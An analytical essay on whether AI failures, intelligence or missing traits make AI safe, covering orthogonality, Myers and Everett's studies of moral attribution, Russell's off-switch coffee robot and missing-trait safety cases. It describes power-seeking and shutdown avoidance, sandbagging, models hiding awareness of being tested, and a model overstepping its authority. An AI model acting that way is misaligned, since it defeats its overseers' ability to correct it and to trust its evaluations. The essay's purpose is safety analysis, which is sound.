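Chatbots sometimes fail at problems a ten-year-old can solve, and some people conclude that such systems can't be dangerous. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a serious case that these failures matter. She objects to people trusting AI in real use because of its test results, but she doesn't conclude that AI is harmless.

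One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but subtracting the small ones gives 185. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse when such details were added. Mitchell also describes a program that classified skin lesions accurately, partly because photographs of malignant lesions often included a ruler.

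These failures support a better argument than the one about ten-year-olds. A long cyberattack takes many steps in unfamiliar conditions, against people trying to stop it. A system with unpredictable gaps in its abilities will probably run into one of those gaps, and defenders can look for others. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects such gaps to remain in language models. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika, he says developers can train a model on common questions, but there are always rarer ones on which it suddenly looks stupid.

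The argument that an AI lacks much harder skills because it fails an easy task relies on the human pattern. The inference works well for people. Suppose one person in 100 could design a serious cyberattack. If 1% of those people would get the kiwi problem wrong, compared with 20% of everyone else, a wrong answer lowers the chance that someone could design the attack from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000. But if AI models that can design the attack make such mistakes as often as models that can't, a wrong answer is no evidence about whether a model can design one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare AI's odd mistakes to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that they lack general intelligence.

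Newer results have also weakened the evidence for brittleness. Changing the names in a planning problem, like adding the detail about small kiwis, doesn't affect the solution. Disguised names badly hurt GPT-4's planning in 2023, but they made little difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro on much harder problems. Mitchell's wider point, that test scores are a poor guide to real work, has held up better. But poor results at real work don't prove that a model is safe. Anthropic restricts Claude Fable 5.2 in some fields even though the model still fails most freelance projects.

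Mistakes do offer some protection if people notice them. If an attack has a 10% chance of working each time, 20 independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. If defenders also have a 30% chance of catching and permanently stopping the attacker after each failure, the chance of the attacker ever succeeding falls to about 27%.

### Clever enough to know better

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that this is absurd because the machine would have to be brilliant enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand a simple request. He argues that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals.

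Some philosophers have made the stronger claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, trace this claim to Socrates, who thought that nobody knowingly does wrong. It assumes that moral truths are facts, which a more intelligent agent should find more easily, and that recognising a moral reason motivates any rational agent to act on it.

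According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Stuart Armstrong adds that the goal mustn't be too complex for the agent or refer to the agent's own intelligence. The thesis is about what is possible, so intelligence and good behaviour could still be correlated in practice.

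The usual argument for the thesis starts from David Hume's point that facts about how the world is don't by themselves settle how it ought to be. An agent can therefore get better at predicting the world without changing what it wants. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) likewise distinguishes intelligence, the ability to optimise for a given goal, from wisdom, which includes asking whether the goal is worth pursuing.

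The reassurance assumes that moral competence (understanding what is right) comes with moral motivation (caring about it). Most people who understand why kicking a dog is wrong don't want to kick one, but some people with psychopathy understand moral rules well and feel little need to follow them. Pinker's objection works against stories in which a machine misunderstands its instructions, but not against those in which it understands them and pursues something else.

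In a small test reported in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. As Thorstad says, we can't assume that such a system would need to be given its goals as crude formulas. But its answer is better evidence of competence than of motivation. The same model argued for enslaving humans after researchers fine-tuned it on insecure code.

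*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from values too sharply. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. That may be true of living things, but it isn't very reassuring, because those values serve the organism's own needs. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) argues from test results that systems approaching general intelligence naturally gain common sense, which would make the paperclip scenario unlikely. But if developers trained the tested models to behave well, the results can't show that intelligence alone produced the good behavior.

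### What people infer from an intelligent machine

Myers and Everett tested whether people infer morality from intelligence. They ran nine studies with about 3,900 participants, mainly British, and registered their plans in advance. In the five main studies, participants read about a man called Tom or an AI system called OmegaAI. Some read that experts had rated the agent's intelligence as very high or very low. Others rated the agent when its intelligence was low, then again after a pill (for Tom) or a breakthrough in machine learning (for OmegaAI) had made it superhuman.

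Participants rated the more intelligent agents as more moral. In a study of 695 people, the description of intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variance in moral ratings, after allowing for the study's other factors. In a before-and-after study of 739 people, the jump in intelligence raised moral ratings by about 0.2 points for Tom and 1.1 points for OmegaAI on a seven-point scale.

Participants might only have meant that a more intelligent machine would know more about moral rules. The later studies therefore defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and asked separately about moral competence and moral motivation. Among 353 people, the machine's described intelligence accounted for 50% of the variance in judgments of its moral competence and 16% in judgments of its moral motivation, again after allowing for other factors. So people also expected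 a machine that was better at achieving its goals to care more about fairness, helping others and avoiding harm.

The table shows the effects of increased intelligence in the last two studies as Cohen's d, the average change measured in standard deviations. In the study of 362 people, participants rated the agent before and after the increase. In the study of 365, participants said directly how much they expected each trait to change.

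| Trait | OmegaAI, before and after | Tom, before and after | OmegaAI, expected change | Tom, expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral motivation | 1.07 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 1.05 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | −0.17 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Through bundling, greater intelligence made OmegaAI seem much more trustworthy, but it didn't reliably make it seem less dangerous. Perceived danger fell slightly in one of these studies, rose in the other, and didn't change in two of the earlier ones. People may expect a cleverer machine to have better intentions but also to be capable of more harm.

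The effect on moral ratings was large and appeared in several designs, but the machines were imaginary and participants had little other information about them. The effect can't come entirely from participants applying to machines a pattern they learned from people, because in the before-and-after studies they made the inference more strongly about OmegaAI than about Tom. Some may have assumed that developers would also make a better machine more ethical.

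The participants may be roughly right about current AI. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models tend to agree more with human moral judgements, but they attribute this mostly to safety training. If so, the inference fails when developers neglect that training or someone removes it. Even a developer that does a lot of safety work can't rely on the pattern, as OpenAI found when GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its authority more than its predecessor did.

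### The wish to dominate

Other critics say that people who fear AI are the ones bundling traits. Pinker argues that they confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. Human reasoning "comes bundled" with goals such as defeating rivals and gathering resources because natural selection is competitive, but a designed machine needn't have those goals. In Edge's *WHAT DO YOU THINK ABOUT MACHINES THAT THINK?* (2015), Pinker had already accused pessimists of projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

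The neuroscientist Tony Zador and LeCun make the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). Intelligence helped our ancestors gain social dominance, they say, but like horns, it doesn't create a wish to dominate. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Orangutans are also intelligent, but they live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. The males of both do fight, usually over mates, so Zador and LeCun suspect that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

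A few species can't establish a general rule, but it's true that human ambition is no reason to expect ambition in a machine. The argument still doesn't show that a machine will lack ambition. In his *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, the AI researcher Alex Turner points out that evolution isn't the only possible source of a survival instinct. Language models, for instance, learn from text by people who have such instincts.

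Pinker, Zador and LeCun also assume that intelligence and goals are separate, as in the orthogonality thesis. If they are, intelligence alone won't make a machine want to dominate us, or make it kind. A machine may balance its goals very well, as Pinker expects, but that protects people only if human welfare is one of those goals.

LeCun is more optimistic about this. In his conversation with Manyika, he compares future AI systems to research assistants and says people will still be their boss even if the systems are better at research. This comparison also relies on a human pattern. Human assistants usually follow instructions partly because they need wages and references. An AI system needs neither, so its obedience would have to come from its training or from outside controls.

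### Power as a means

The main reply to the dominance argument is that a machine could seek power because power is useful, without wanting it for its own sake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave an example in a 2019 exchange with LeCun, Zador and others, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. Someone might switch it off first, but the robot can press a button that disables that person.

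Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for the coffee, and the person has a probability p of switching the robot off. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing is therefore better for any p above 0, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct or a wish for power.

LeCun replied that leaving out safeguards would be as stupid as building a car without brakes. Zador added that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. We can add both points to the example. If harming the person carries a penalty c, and retaliation has a chance q of preventing the coffee delivery, the robot gains by pressing only when

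p > q + c.

An AI system with a large enough penalty for harming a person leaves that person alone. The dispute is then whether designers can set suitable penalties for every serious harm. LeCun said that people can change an objective when problems appear, as Facebook did when it stopped maximising clicks. Russell replied that this proved his point, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reaches billions of people. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, suggested that LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept even a 0.1% risk to humanity.

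Russell's reply depends on the robot being goal-directed, but not on it wanting to dominate. His robot takes any action that makes the coffee more likely, and it knows about the off switch and the button. A robot that knew the same things but gave up at the first obstacle would leave the person alone. Turner now adds that it is a mistake to treat rewards as specifying a system's goals. Rewards shape a model's behaviour during training, but the model needn't end up pursuing them.

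The philosopher Christian Tarsney makes the assumption explicit in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* His agent always chooses the action with the highest expected value by its own ranking of outcomes. He partly defends the idea that power is useful for most goals, but finds that we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. The idea is more useful for predicting behaviour when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-total power. Tarsney leaves open whether highly capable AI must have goals, but thinks developers will probably choose to build systems with goals.

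Thorstad objects that a useful thing isn't always worth pursuing. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI system would have to care very little about people to disempower all of humanity for its goals. This is a good reason not to treat catastrophe as automatic. But Thorstad's scruples come from a human upbringing and human concerns, and researchers would have to show that an AI system had similar scruples and acted on them.

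### Safe because a trait is missing

A safety argument can also start from a trait that a system lacks. If a particular kind of harm requires planning, situational awareness and persistence, a system that lacks any one of them can't cause that harm. This reasoning doesn't depend on how closely the traits are linked. For example, however well AlphaGo plays, it can't plot against its makers, because it represents nothing beyond the Go board.

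The argument is sound only if the harm requires the missing trait. A model can't fake good behaviour during training unless it recognises that it is being trained, but it can cause an accident without knowing this. The developer must also check that people, software or other models won't supply the trait, and repeat the test when the model or its tools change.

The test must measure the trait itself. To show that a model can't secretly sabotage code, for example, testers could ask it to do so in a simplified setting, train it for the task, and give it good tools and many attempts. If the model still almost always fails, it probably can't do the harder real task either. The main remaining worry is that it might be failing on purpose.

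The argument is much weaker if the developer measures a different trait that, in people, usually accompanies the one the system is thought to lack. Suppose a system scores two standard deviations below average on a test of the other trait, and the unmeasured trait is dangerous if it is above average. If both traits follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.8, the chance that the unmeasured trait is dangerous is about 0.4%. If they correlate at only 0.2 among AI systems, the chance is about 34%, and a developer who assumed a correlation of 0.8 would be badly overconfident.

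It is easy to make this mistake with situational awareness and take a model's silence as a sign that it hasn't noticed a test, because people who notice one often say so. Claude Mythos Preview rarely mentioned testing when its internal state suggested that it suspected a test, so counting its comments would have missed nearly all of those cases.

Low scores can also reflect low effort. Examiners usually assume that candidates are trying, but in Everitt and colleagues' experiments with blocks, models often measured less carefully than they could have. Someone who looked only at the finished towers might have concluded that the models couldn't measure accurately. Better instructions or further training might then reveal an ability that people had assumed was absent when they argued that the models were safe.

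How a system works can also be a misleading guide to what it can do. LeCun argues that a pure language model can't really plan, because it produces one token after another without searching for the best plan. He accepts that some newer systems do a primitive kind of search by generating many answers and choosing among them. But Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more planning problems than the best specialised program, so developers can see that it can plan without settling how it does so.

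It is harder to show that a model lacks a harmful propensity, such as a tendency to deceive, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during that test. That is why Apollo Research didn't count GPT-6 Astra's good behaviour in tests as substantial evidence that it was safe.
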